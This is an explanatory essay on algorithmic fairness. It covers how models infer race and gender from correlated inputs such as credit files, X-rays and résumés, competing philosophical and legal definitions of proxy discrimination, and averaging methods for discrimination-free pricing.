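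It is also hard to decide which inputs to delete. A developer might delete every input whose correlation with gender exceeds 0.3. In the browsing example, each website's correlation is only 0.1, so the developer would keep all 401 sites and the model could still identify gender 98% of the time. A stricter cutoff would remove those sites, but almost everything people do is slightly related to gender, so the model would be left with very few inputs. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* adds that developers cannot always anticipate which patterns a model will use to approximate the attribute.

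*Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) examined this process in letters for a medical residency program. The researchers first replaced all names and gendered pronouns with female ones, but language models could still guess the applicant's gender with 63% accuracy. Over several rounds, the researchers then masked the adjectives, verbs and nouns that the models relied on, and accuracy fell to 60%. The signal was weak to begin with, but most of it remained.

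Deletion can even backfire when a person makes the final decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) analyzes a decision-maker who holds biased beliefs about a group and consults a machine's predictions. Removing close proxies may then increase disparities, because the predictions become less informative about how the groups really differ and do less to correct the person's beliefs. This result is theoretical and doesn't show how often the effect occurs in practice.

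If a model uses race directly, auditors can examine how that input affects its predictions. *Distill-and-Compare* (2017) points out that removing race spreads any bias in a complicated way across all the inputs correlated with it, which makes the bias harder to detect and correct.

### Transforming the inputs instead

Other methods keep the inputs but transform them so that they no longer carry information about the group. The simplest version subtracts each group's average, which for x in the credit example is 0.2 in group 0 and 0.8 in group 1. The new input is uncorrelated with g, and a linear model trained on it learns the true slope of 0.10. Its average prediction is 20% for both groups.

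However, the new input takes the values −0.2 and 0.8 in group 0 and −0.8 and 0.2 in group 1, so anyone who sees the number can tell which group the person is in. A linear model cannot use this information, but a decision tree can, and it would recover all four true default rates in the table.

Independence is a stricter condition than zero correlation. If z is the transformed version of the inputs, usually called a representation, then z has to have the same distribution in both groups:

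P(z | g = 0) = P(z | g = 1)

A common method aims for a representation, z, that predicts the outcome without revealing the group. It trains three models together. An encoder turns the inputs into z, a predictor estimates the outcome from z, and an adversary predicts the group from z. Training adjusts the encoder to make the predictor more accurate and the adversary less accurate. The developers need the group column during training, but not afterward. Wang and colleagues list variants for cases where only some people have disclosed their group.

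With enough inputs, an encoder may be able to keep information that predicts default and is distributed equally across the groups. But when the credit file is a single yes-or-no input, an encoder that doesn't know the group can produce the same distribution in both groups only by ignoring the file, which returns everyone's predicted risk of default to 20%.

If independence holds, nobody can learn a person's group from the score. The groups also have the same approval rate at any shared cutoff, as *Classification* notes, although separate cutoffs for each group could make the rates differ. The guarantee covers only z, so group information can return if the lender later adds a zip code alongside it. Parikh and colleagues also found that many methods fall short of independence in practice.

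Independence does not change the outcomes, so with default rates of 7% and 33% the scores cannot be calibrated for both groups. Equal approval rates can also hide differences in how carefully applicants are chosen. *Classification* describes a hypothetical company that hires the same share of applicants from two groups but selects diligently in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen employees will do worse on average, giving their group a bad track record that the next model can learn from. In medicine, some treatments legitimately depend on race because it is correlated with underlying causes of disease, and making prescriptions independent of race could harm patients.

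### Race in medical images

A chest X-ray consists of pixels, so it has no race column to delete. Radiologists have generally believed that they cannot tell a patient's race from the image.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. These scores include tests on images from hospitals not used in training.

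The researchers then looked for the source of the signal. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, diagnoses with at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build with about 0.65. The signal was spread across the image, since a ninth of an image was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. Models could still predict race from images filtered until no anatomy was visible.

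Heart ultrasound gave a different result. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) used more than 500,000 videos from two Californian health systems. Their models predicted sex well, with an AUC of 0.85 at the hospital that had not supplied the training data, and estimated age to within about nine years. They predicted race much less well, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.71.

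They also tested where this modest ability might come from. They built training sets in which White patients were mostly men and the other patients mostly women, varied the imbalance, and did the same with age. The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 depending on the mix. At the extreme, it was about as high as the AUC for sex or age itself, so the model could appear to predict race by recognizing men or older people.

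This does not explain the X-ray results, because Gichoya and colleagues found that race remained predictable within groups of similar age and among patients of the same sex. It does show that a model can reach a high AUC without finding anything specific to race. Later studies point to other ordinary causes. *RadDiff* (2026), which generates descriptions of how two sets of images differ, compared X-rays of White and Asian patients and attributed the models' success largely to non-biological factors. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that models given heart MRI scans relied mainly on features outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and flaws in the image.

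Sometimes a model can infer race from the way a measuring device works. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) matched 844 Black and 844 White intensive-care patients by age, gender, diagnosis and severity of illness. A model using heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.74. Most of the signal came from pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen by shining light through the skin and are affected by its color. Without blood pressure, the AUC was 0.72 with oximeter readings and 0.60 with oxygen measured through a line in an artery.

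### Whether image models use what they could learn

A model that could learn to predict a patient's race does not necessarily do so when trained to detect pneumonia. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a model to diagnose diseases from chest X-rays, froze it, and then tested how well its internal features predicted race. The AUC was 0.64, far below that of models trained to predict race.

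Researchers have tried to remove information about race from medical images. Blacking out everything outside the lungs reduced the AUC for predicting race from 0.62 to 0.57 on images from a hospital other than the one where the model was trained, but it also reduced the AUC for diagnosis from 0.74 to 0.70. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs reduced the AUC for race to 0.59 and left the AUC for diagnosis almost unchanged. So removing group information does not always reduce accuracy much, but neither method removed all of it, and neither made much difference on images from the training hospital.

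Image models that are not given race or gender can still have different error rates for different groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 models that looked for 13 findings in chest X-rays. At the two hospitals that recorded race, no model ranked patients significantly better in one racial group than in another. But when the same cutoff was used for every group, false positive rates differed significantly by race for 107 of the models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 extra false positives per 100 images without the finding.

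The pattern held even when the part of the model that processes the image was untrained and had random settings, so it is unlikely that the models had all learned to use race as a shortcut during training. More probably, the images of different groups differ in ways that shift the scores, perhaps because the patients differ in age or in how ill they are. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals check the cutoff for each group before retraining a model, which requires knowing each patient's race.

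Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) observe in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* that with data like these it is not always clear whether a model is aware of race. They cite the heart ultrasound study as an example of highly accurate prediction, but the study did not find that. A model without a race column is blind to race for the purposes of most rules about inputs, but its images may contain much of the same information.

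### Names, hobbies and language

Text reveals even more about race and gender. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) tested Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight language model, on classifying people by name. The model matched the expected race in 94.9% of cases and the expected gender in 87.3%. Most of the gender errors were on less common or ambiguous names.

Models can infer ethnicity and gender from résumés even after names are removed. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymized résumés that included details such as languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. It measured their performance with F1, which combines how many members of a group a model finds with how often its guesses are right. A perfect score is 1. The models scored 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender.

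The two attributes left different traces. Ethnicity depended almost entirely on the languages people listed, and without them the score fell to 0.130. Gender came out gradually as the details accumulated:

- With languages only, the score was 0.474, no better than with no details at all.
- Adding activities raised it to 0.774.
- Volunteering brought it to 0.861, and hobbies to 0.980.

*Beyond the Name* (2026) suggests that deleting the language section of a résumé would not be enough to hide an applicant's ethnicity. It kept the listed languages the same on every résumé and varied other cultural cues. Open-weight models still identified the intended group 75.7% of the time. Every model was always right when the cues were obvious. With the faintest cues, accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models, and the models tended to name a group even when they had the option not to.

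Results also depend on who wrote the text. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) studied anonymized German résumés that language models had written. Gender was still strongly recoverable from a few word choices, including neutral ones such as *Fachkraft* (skilled worker), while ethnicity was only weakly recoverable. The study therefore reveals more about how language models write than about how German men and women do.

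As with the X-rays, guessing people's group is not the same as treating them differently because of it. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested for different treatment. It inserted names typical of different ethnic groups into 211 short biographies and had 19 models annotate pairs that were identical except for the name. Any consistent difference in the annotations must therefore come from the name. As the title indicates, the models reproduced racial stereotypes. Dialect can similarly affect the results of software that flags toxic comments, even if the software has no record of the speaker's race. Wang and colleagues note that dialect may be the most important thing to examine in such software.

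### Why the inputs are related to the group

In the credit example, what the blind model recovers about the group depends on δ, which was 0.6 because thin files were four times as common in group 1. If half of each group had thin files, δ would be zero. The blind model would learn the true slope of 0.10, and deleting the column alone would make its predictions independent of the group. The average prediction would still be wrong for each group, at 20% for both when the actual rates were 10% and 30%, but the difference between the groups would no longer raise the predictions for people with thin files.

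How closely a lender's other inputs track race and gender depends mostly on what happened before it collected any data. A person's credit file is thin because few lenders have lent to them and reported the loans. If banks turned away one group more often, or stayed out of the segregated neighborhoods where its members lived, more of its members will have thin files today. Segregation also makes addresses correlate with race, and occupations correlate with gender because men and women tend to work in different jobs.

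The other examples have similar explanations. *Classification* describes an imaginary company that predicts income from DNA. The company could do better than chance in the United States without finding any gene for earning money, because DNA reveals ancestry, which is correlated with income there. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), a model predicted with an AUC of 0.70 whether patients were insured through Medicaid, the US program for people with low incomes, possibly because it was detecting their age. Duffy and colleagues point out that the illnesses visible in heart scans partly reflect social conditions, and regard systematic differences in these illnesses between racial groups as a mark of structural racism. If a developer deletes the race column from any of these datasets, the files, addresses and scans will still differ between groups as long as access to credit, housing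 and health care does.

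## When a correlated feature counts as a stand-in for race or gender

Almost every fact about a person correlates at least slightly with race or gender, so correlation alone cannot make a feature a proxy. Even a strongly correlated feature may not be one. Michael Carl Tschantz's *What is Proxy Discrimination?* gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele, which is associated with race. A clinic can use the test to predict who will get sickle-cell anemia. The result also gives some information about the patient's race, but it predicts the disease because the allele causes it, so it would be odd to call the test a stand-in for race.

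In *Why the Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman distinguishes a practical problem from a conceptual one. The practical problem is that when developers remove one proxy from a model, it will use another. The conceptual problem, which the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson named the hard proxy problem, is to explain what makes a feature a proxy. Without some answer, developers don't know what they are trying to remove.

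### Four tests and three features

Suppose a lender's model uses applicants' zip codes and incomes, and an employer's model for recommending promotions uses the length of employees' parental leave. Four tests in the literature give different results on whether these features are stand-ins for race or gender.

| Test | Zip code | Income | Long parental leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity: the feature predicts the protected attribute | Strong for race where housing is segregated | Weaker for race and gender | Strong for gender among those who took it |
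| Use: the feature changes the model's output | Yes, if the model gives it weight | Yes, if the model gives it weight | Yes, if the model gives it weight |
| Intention: someone chose the feature to reach a group | Rarely, if an algorithm chose it | Rarely | Rarely |
| Reason: the feature helps only because it tracks the attribute | Partly, since it also tracks wealth | Mostly not, since borrowers repay out of income | Depends on why leave-takers get lower ratings |

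A feature's capacity to stand in for race or gender depends on how one measures it. Imagine a company with equal numbers of men and women, where 5% of the women and 0.5% of the men took more than twelve weeks of leave last year. About 91% of the people who took long leave are women, so the feature nearly identifies the gender of anyone who has it. But the correlation between long leave and gender across the company is only 0.14, because most women took no long leave either. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* adds that capacity depends on the population. A feature might be unrelated to race worldwide, strongly related to it in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and strongly related in Atlanta. If a company sells its software worldwide but most of its customers are in Atlanta, it is unclear which population matters.

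*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) is the source of the test based on reasons. In its main example, the law bars a life insurer from using genetic information, but the insurer's algorithm learns that members of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease make more claims. Membership predicts claims only because it reveals who has the genetic predisposition. If the insurer added genetic test results to the model, membership would no longer help predict claims. Charging members more would also discourage people from joining the group, and Prince and Schwarcz count discouraging socially valuable behavior among the harms that such laws exist to prevent.

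This test can give opposite results for two identical models. In the company with the leave figures above, suppose managers rate women 10 points lower than men and ignore leave. People with long leave will have lower average ratings, because most of them are women, and a model without gender will learn to subtract about 4 points for long leave. Adding gender to the model reduces this penalty to zero, so long leave is a proxy. Now suppose managers treat men and women alike but take 4 points off anyone who took long leave. A model without gender learns the same penalty, but adding gender leaves it unchanged, so long leave is not a proxy. In both cases, women are ten times as likely as men to incur the penalty.

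Hellman objects that the test also misses unintentional redlining. A zip code predicts repayment partly through its residents' wealth and income, so it still helps predict repayment after the lender controls for race. The test therefore doesn't count zip code as a proxy for race, even though it may be the best-known one in American lending.

### Capacity, use and what connects them

Tschantz collected definitions from earlier work and broke them down into seven relationships between a possible proxy, the attribute it might stand for (the target) and the model's predictions. Four of them are simple:

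- **Capacity.** The proxy can predict the target.
- **Proxy use.** The proxy influences the predictions.
- **Target unused.** The model does not use the target itself.
- **Bottom-line impact.** The predictions end up associated with the target.

The other three hold when one relationship brings about another:

- **Consequential use.** Using the proxy produces the bottom-line impact.
- **Substitution.** The model uses the proxy because it does not use the target.
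- **Capacity-induced use.** The model uses the proxy because the proxy can predict the target.

Tschantz holds that a feature with no capacity is not a proxy, and that proxy discrimination generally also requires use. The other elements strengthen the case for calling something proxy discrimination. Prince and Schwarcz's definition, for example, amounts to capacity-induced use.

Models can often infer race or gender without using that ability to make their predictions. Chest X-ray models could have learned to identify patients' race, but that does not show that they used this ability to diagnose disease. Even a feature that reveals race or gender and affects the prediction is not necessarily a stand-in. A gym might predict which exit a member will leave by from the locker room they use. The locker room reveals the member's sex and affects the prediction, but the model uses it because one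 locker room is nearer to one exit.

Substitution and capacity-induced use usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. Suppose a lender can reach the accuracy it needs by using either a protected attribute or a second feature that is expensive to collect and carries no information about the attribute. If the law bans the protected attribute, the lender will buy the second feature as a substitute. Conversely, some algorithms use every feature that correlates with the outcome. Such an algorithm may use zip code because it predicts race, which predicts default, and would keep using zip code even if race were available.

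Each element also has several definitions. For example, two recognized tests for use can give different results. Suppose a credit model adds 10 points for living in a certain zip code and subtracts 10 for renting, and everyone who moves to that zip code becomes a renter. An auditor who changes only the zip code will see the score change, but one who also lets renting change as a result will not.

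*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), which developed methods for detecting and removing proxies inside models, takes a stricter view of capacity. Under its definition, as Tschantz describes it, the proxy and the attribute must predict each other. Long parental leave would score poorly because gender is a poor predictor of who takes it. An individual locker would also score poorly, because it reveals a gym member's sex but can't be guessed from it.

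Tschantz concludes that no set of these elements is clearly necessary and sufficient, and finds no firm cutoffs for how strong they must be. A ban on proxy discrimination as such would either need an artificially narrow definition or rule out almost all classification. That is a reasonable conclusion about the word "proxy", but a regulator still has to decide which inputs a lender may use.

### Johnson's historical test

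Johnson (2024) offers a different answer in *The Hard Proxy Problem*, a talk whose full version appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. Johnson claims that a feature can be about a protected group without anyone having meant it to be. The subtitle, "Proxies aren't intentional, they're intentional", uses the word first in its everyday sense of "deliberate" and then in the philosophical sense of being about something, as a thought can be about Paris.

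A theory of proxies should therefore explain what connects the feature to the group. Johnson thinks theories based on a decision-maker's intentions require too much thought from the decision-maker. An algorithm that learns to give lower scores to people from certain neighborhoods has no motives, and its developer may not know what it has learned. Theories based on correlation require too little, since a correlation may have nothing to do with why the algorithm selects the people it does.

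Under Johnson's own historical test, a feature is a proxy for a protected group if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against that group. Zip codes clearly count as proxies where banks and governments enforced segregation, because past discrimination helps explain who lives where. The test also allows for a simpler case, in which an algorithm explicitly represents race or gender internally, which Johnson regards as ordinary discrimination.

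According to Hellman, Johnson does not require any present-day correlation between the feature and the group, and calls the focus on correlation a red herring. Suppose banks refused for decades to lend to Black families in a neighborhood. The housing decayed, most of the families left, and the residents are now as racially mixed as the rest of the city. On this view, the neighborhood's zip code could still be a proxy for race if a model gives the area a lower score because of its poor housing. But many of the people the model harms would be White, and it is not obvious that harming them discriminates against Black people. Johnson could reply that the theory explains what the feature is about, and that whether using it wrongs anyone is a separate question.

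The Facebook group is a harder case for Johnson. People with a genetic disease would probably form support groups even in a society that had never discriminated against them, so the historical test does not count membership as a proxy, although it seems to be an obvious one. Johnson might say that the insurer's algorithm represents the genetic condition itself, but a single yes-or-no entry for group membership hardly seems to represent the condition.

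Hellman also objects to how Johnson arrives at the theory. Johnson starts from cases that feel morally dubious and assumes the features in them have a significant connection to the protected group. Johnson admits this method is fallible but defends it as useful because intuitions are strongest in such cases. Hellman replies that these intuitions may instead track whether the law should treat the feature as if it were race or gender.

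It is also unclear how many features the test would count as proxies. Past discrimination helps explain incomes, schooling, credit files and much else. If any contribution from discrimination makes a feature a proxy, then most of a lender's inputs are proxies for race. If only a large contribution does, the theory needs a way to measure the contribution and a cutoff, and these requirements also caused problems for the statistical tests.

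### Whether the feature should count as race

Hellman suggests that people who argue about proxies are often asking whether the law should treat a correlated feature as if it were the protected attribute. Calling a feature a proxy in this sense means that whoever uses it must give the same strong justification that using the attribute itself would require, but it doesn't make the use wrong.

Whether a correlated feature counts as a stand-in for race or gender depends partly on what discrimination is. In one of Hellman's examples, a manager named Jack consciously rejects race as a factor but unconsciously rates a Black applicant's qualifications lower. Jack discriminated by race if discrimination depends on what caused the decision, but not if it depends on the reasons he takes himself to have. On the reasons view, a feature is a proxy only if someone deliberately chose it as one, so an algorithm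 would almost never use a proxy unless a person had instructed it to. The causes view is compatible with all the main accounts of proxies.

Whether a feature counts as a proxy also depends on why the law protects race and gender. Hellman thinks it is because treating people differently on these grounds is especially likely to demean them. On this view, a hiring algorithm that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, uses a proxy for sex, because rejecting Wellesley graduates expresses much the same thing as rejecting women. Zip code is a less clear case, but the public association between redlining and race makes it a plausible proxy.

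This approach handles single, well-known features better than the combinations of features that models typically find. A model could use hundreds of websites to identify women with near-perfect accuracy. Hardly anyone would see a message about women in any one of those websites, so it is unclear whether using them would demean anyone in Hellman's sense, even if the model made the same predictions as one that used gender.

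### What the tests assume about race and gender

An auditor who has a column for race and access to the model can measure capacity and use with very little theory. But the result applies only to race as that column records it, whether from people's own answers or a police officer's impressions.

The other tests require more assumptions. Suppose adding self-reported race to a lending model reduces the weight on zip code by 30%. Someone using the test from Prince and Schwarcz might conclude that the remaining 70% has nothing to do with race. But some of it may reflect wealth differences between neighborhoods that were produced by segregation. The regression cannot determine whether those differences are part of race or only correlated with it.

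According to Hellman, the philosopher Lily Hu argues that some correlations a model finds reveal social facts that define what it is to be Black. On this view, which Hu calls thick constructivist, a model that uses such a fact is using part of race rather than a stand-in for it. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* makes the more general point that every approach to defining a racial proxy relies on some assumption about how race and the proxy are related.

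Parental leave raises the same question about gender. A mother may take leave to recover from childbirth, because her husband earns more, or because her employer expects women to look after babies. Johnson's test requires someone to decide which of these reasons trace back to discrimination against women. A test based on the employer's intentions relies on the employer's idea of gender, so it only appears to avoid the issue. An employer who says he wants to avoid "people with family commitments" may or may not have women in mind.

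Hellman thinks the distinction between being part of a trait and being a proxy for it matters less in practice than it seems. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, the law should treat wheelchair use as disability whether it is part of disability or a proxy for it. This argument applies only when both answers lead to the same treatment. Hellman concedes that some features may be part of race on a thick constructivist view without qualifying as proxies for it, and for those features the dispute about what race is still matters.

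### Intention in US law

American courts have mostly looked at intent to decide whether using a proxy counts as disparate treatment, as a decision based on race itself would, or only as disparate impact. Disparate treatment is harder to justify. Under the Constitution, a government that treats people differently by race has to meet the most demanding standard of justification, and the standard for sex is somewhat lower.

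The leading case is *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Supreme Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted the preference because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. Johnson's test would support the opposite conclusion, since the military had excluded women from most positions, which helps explain why nearly all veterans were men.

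Courts have also defined the protected attributes narrowly, leaving some associated features unprotected. Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, does not define race, sex or national origin. *Protecting Protected Characteristics* (2024) describes how judges have interpreted these terms in ways that let employers act on hairstyles associated with race, impose different appearance standards on men and women, and use citizenship in ways that disadvantage people by national origin. The outcomes of these cases depended largely on how judges defined the protected attributes.

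Lenders may not use race or sex as inputs, but they may use income even though it correlates with both. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) quotes the official commentary that used to explain why. An income requirement might exclude more women and minority applicants, but it was probably allowed if it had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness. The lender also had to consider whether a less harmful method would meet the same need. This reasoning was part of disparate impact, which the CFPB dropped from its credit regulation in 2026. The regulation now bans neutral criteria only when someone intends them as proxies.

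The change was part of a wider federal policy. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact rules a low priority and to begin repealing regulations based on them. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact provisions in its rules for organizations that receive federal money. Workers can still sue private employers for disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

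### Neutral substitutes in university admissions

Proxies can also help the groups that discrimination has harmed. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against admissions programs that gave weight to applicants' race, but it allowed universities to consider how race has affected an applicant's life. Fagan gives the example of a Native American applicant who showed courage in overcoming discrimination. A university may reward that courage but may not assume that every Native American applicant has it.

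The Court also warned universities that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". Fagan says they may still recruit on the basis of income, languages spoken or whether an applicant's parents went to college, even though these correlate with race. It is less clear whether they may adopt such criteria in order to admit more Black and Latino students. Hellman quotes a July 2025 memorandum in which the Justice Department takes the view that neutral criteria working as proxies break federal law if someone designed or applied them to advantage or disadvantage people by race or another protected characteristic. The memorandum's examples include "lived experience" and geographic targeting.

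Hellman disagrees about the preference for first-generation students. In Hellman's view, favoring people whose parents did not attend college does not express what favoring a race expresses, so the preference should not be treated as race even if the university hoped to increase diversity. The law is unsettled. *Feeney* requires intention before a neutral criterion counts as disparate treatment, but it leaves open whether an intention to increase diversity is enough.

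The federal emphasis on intention has uneven effects. A university that deliberately adopts a preference for first-generation students risks a finding that it used a proxy. A lender whose algorithm selects zip codes as a predictor of default has no such intention and largely escapes the amended credit rule, even if the effect on Black applicants is much larger. Developers may also have a reason not to examine their models closely, because keeping a feature after learning what it does could look deliberate.

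### Inextricable links in European law

European courts don't require intent to find discrimination. Under EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably on grounds of a protected characteristic, and an employer or lender generally cannot justify it. Indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, is lawful if the practice is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. An employer or lender can therefore defend using a proxy much more easily if it counts as indirect discrimination.

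Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, argue that a blind model can discriminate directly if it uses a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. The Court of Justice of the European Union treated pregnancy this way in *Dekker* (1990), finding that a decision based on pregnancy was discrimination on grounds of sex. In the British case *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a swimming pool admitted people free once they reached the state retirement age, 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule did not mention sex, but among people aged 60 to 64, only men had to pay.

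British judges look for an exact correspondence, where everyone the criterion disadvantages has the protected characteristic. The EU court has been more flexible. In *WABE* (2021) it held that a workplace ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct discrimination. But it held that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require head coverings, even though such a ban would also affect someone wearing a large political badge. In *Jyske Finans* (2017) the court held that country of birth is not inextricably linked to ethnic origin, since people of many ethnic origins are born in every country.

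Weerts and colleagues suggest that these cases depend on whether the criterion would have applied to the person but for the protected characteristic. They conclude that direct discrimination requires a deterministic link between the two, while a probabilistic link is enough for indirect discrimination. By this standard, a postal code or a salary would rarely be inextricably linked to race or gender. Maternity leave probably would be, for the same reason as pregnancy. Parental leave that fathers can also take could be grounds for indirect discrimination at most, even if nearly everyone who takes it is a woman.

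A combination of inputs can also act as a proxy. If a school admitted only boys until a certain year, knowing that someone attended it does not show that they are a man, but also knowing that they are over a certain age does. To show how an auditor might find proxies, Weerts and colleagues examined a standard dataset from the 1994 US census. The column for a person's relationship to the head of the household scored only 0.271 for its association with sex, on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor who looked only at that score could miss that two of the column's values identify sex almost perfectly: "husband" applied to 19,715 men and one woman, and "wife" to 2,328 women and three men.

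The model must also use the criterion in a way that significantly influences the outcome. For example, if a women-only gym dismisses an employee for stealing from its changing room, the reason is theft, even though she had access to the room only because she is a woman. Weerts and colleagues warn that the courts have been intuitive and sometimes inconsistent, so passing their tests would not prove that a model is lawful. They also acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether one can imagine changing only a person's race or sex, as the counterfactual requires.

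Gender as a direct input is easier to classify. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU court ruled that insurers could not set premiums by gender, even though gender helps to predict claims. The court struck down an exemption in an EU directive that had let member states permit the practice, with effect from December 21, 2012. Weerts and colleagues describe a model that instead predicts car insurance claims from part-time work, as a proxy for gender, because women drive more safely on average and the insurer has no better measure of careful driving. Prince and Schwarcz would call this proxy discrimination. In EU law it would probably be indirect discrimination, which the insurer could try to justify.

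Auditors need data on protected attributes to find such effects, but EU data protection law places special restrictions on the use of data on racial or ethnic origin, though not on gender. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, created an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems process such specially restricted data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and models.

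### A limit on proxy power

Fagan proposes regulating proxies by degree. If two models predict repayment equally well, the lender should use the one with less total "proxy power". Where accuracy differs, courts and lawmakers could gradually develop caps on proxy power. Fagan thinks a simple cap is cheaper to administer than disputes over every small difference in accuracy.

Fagan illustrates proxy power with a bank that is not allowed to consider marital status. Its model predicts default perfectly from whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint bank accounts they have. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, those two inputs no longer add anything to the prediction, so they were proxies for marital status. The statistician then replaces them with military service, which is unrelated to marital status and predicts default just as well.

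The replacement in this example is impossible. If marital status alone fully explains the differences in default risk between divorced and married applicants, anything else that fully explains them must also identify who is divorced. Fagan acknowledges that such a replacement is unlikely and that military service would probably correlate with marital status, but in the example as stated the correlation would have to be perfect. Comparing equally accurate models is more useful when the protected attribute explains only part of the risk and several features can explain the rest, as in Fagan's other example, where a lender could replace a model based on zip codes with one based on credit scores.

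Caps are harder to defend. In the earlier example, the invented lender's only input was whether a borrower's credit file was thin or thick. A thin file added 22 percentage points to the predicted risk when the model left out the borrower's group and 10 points when group was added as an input, so about 55% of the file's weight came from standing in for group. A cap of 50% would ban the credit file and a cap of 60% would allow it, but the 55% figure doesn't show which cap is right. Banning the file would reduce the model's ability to rank borrowers from 0.67 to 0.5, which is no better than chance.

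The figure can also depend on the algorithm. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* describes two features that predict an outcome equally well because they always agree. Ridge regression, a common method, gives either feature a weight of 1 when it is included alone and 0.5 when both are included, so each appears to be half a proxy for the other. Lasso, another method, may give all the weight to one feature, and which one receives it is unstable. A lender might therefore meet a cap just by changing the method.

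A feature with low proxy power can still have a large effect on a group. If adding race to the model doesn't reduce the weight on income, income has no proxy power by this measure, but an income requirement can still exclude many more Black applicants than White ones. Measuring proxy power by correlation with race would count income as a proxy, but it would also count the sickle-cell test.

Fagan would leave it to plaintiffs to find a less discriminatory model, as long as they can get data for testing. For lending, that proposal relied on the disparate-impact rule that the CFPB has since removed. The data would be a problem in any case, because a plaintiff would usually have to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses. If the lender's model uses zip codes, the plaintiff would be testing whether zip code is a proxy for race with estimates of race that are themselves based partly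 on where applicants live.

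## What a model learns when the column is included

If the lender in the credit-file example adds the group column, its model learns the formula that produced the data, 0.05 + 0.10x + 0.20g. Its predictions match the actual default rates for all four kinds of borrower. The table compares them with the predictions of the blind model and the averaged model, a compromise explained below.

| Borrowers | Share of all borrowers | Aware (= actual rate) | Blind | Averaged |
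|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, thick file | 40% | 5% | 9% | 15% |
| Group 0, thin file | 10% | 15% | 31% | 25% |
| Group 1, thick file | 10% | 25% | 9% | 15% |
| Group 1, thin file | 40% | 35% | 31% | 25% |

The aware model is calibrated for both groups, and its penalty for a thin file is the correct 10 points. It also ranks borrowers better, with an AUC of 0.73 against 0.67 for the blind model.

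But two people with the same file now get predictions 20 points apart if they belong to different groups. A member of group 1 with a thick file, the best record this lender can see, gets a worse score than a member of group 0 with a thin one. The model adds the 20 points for every member of group 1, even those with rich relatives who could cover a missed payment.

### Estimating with the column, predicting without it

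Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a compromise and illustrated it with data from a US system that selects unemployed workers for help finding jobs. Under their proposal, the lender trains the model with the group column, so that the column absorbs the group difference and the other inputs get their correct weights. When it makes predictions, it sets g to its average for everyone. Here the average is 0.5, so the formula becomes 0.15 + 0.10x. Everyone with a thick file gets a prediction of 15% and everyone with a thin file gets 25%, whatever their group.

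Actuaries later developed the same idea as discrimination-free insurance pricing. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, set out the formulas. Both the blind price and the discrimination-free price are averages of the aware prices, but with different weights:

blind price for x = Σ (aware price for x and g) × P(g | x)

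discrimination-free price for x = Σ (aware price for x and g) × P\*(g)

The blind model weights the two groups differently depending on the file, so its 9% for thick files mostly reflects group 0. The discrimination-free price uses the same weights P\* for everyone, so a thin file no longer counts as evidence that someone belongs to group 1. These weights are usually the groups' shares of all customers, which gives 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% = 15% for thick files.

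The averaged model is less accurate than the blind one, because the blind model already makes the best possible predictions from the file alone. The averaged model's root-mean-square error, a typical error that counts large misses more heavily, is 10 points, against 8 for the blind model. Deleting the file as well would be worse, raising the error to 13.6 points. Pope and Sydnor likewise recommend their method over banning the contentious inputs.

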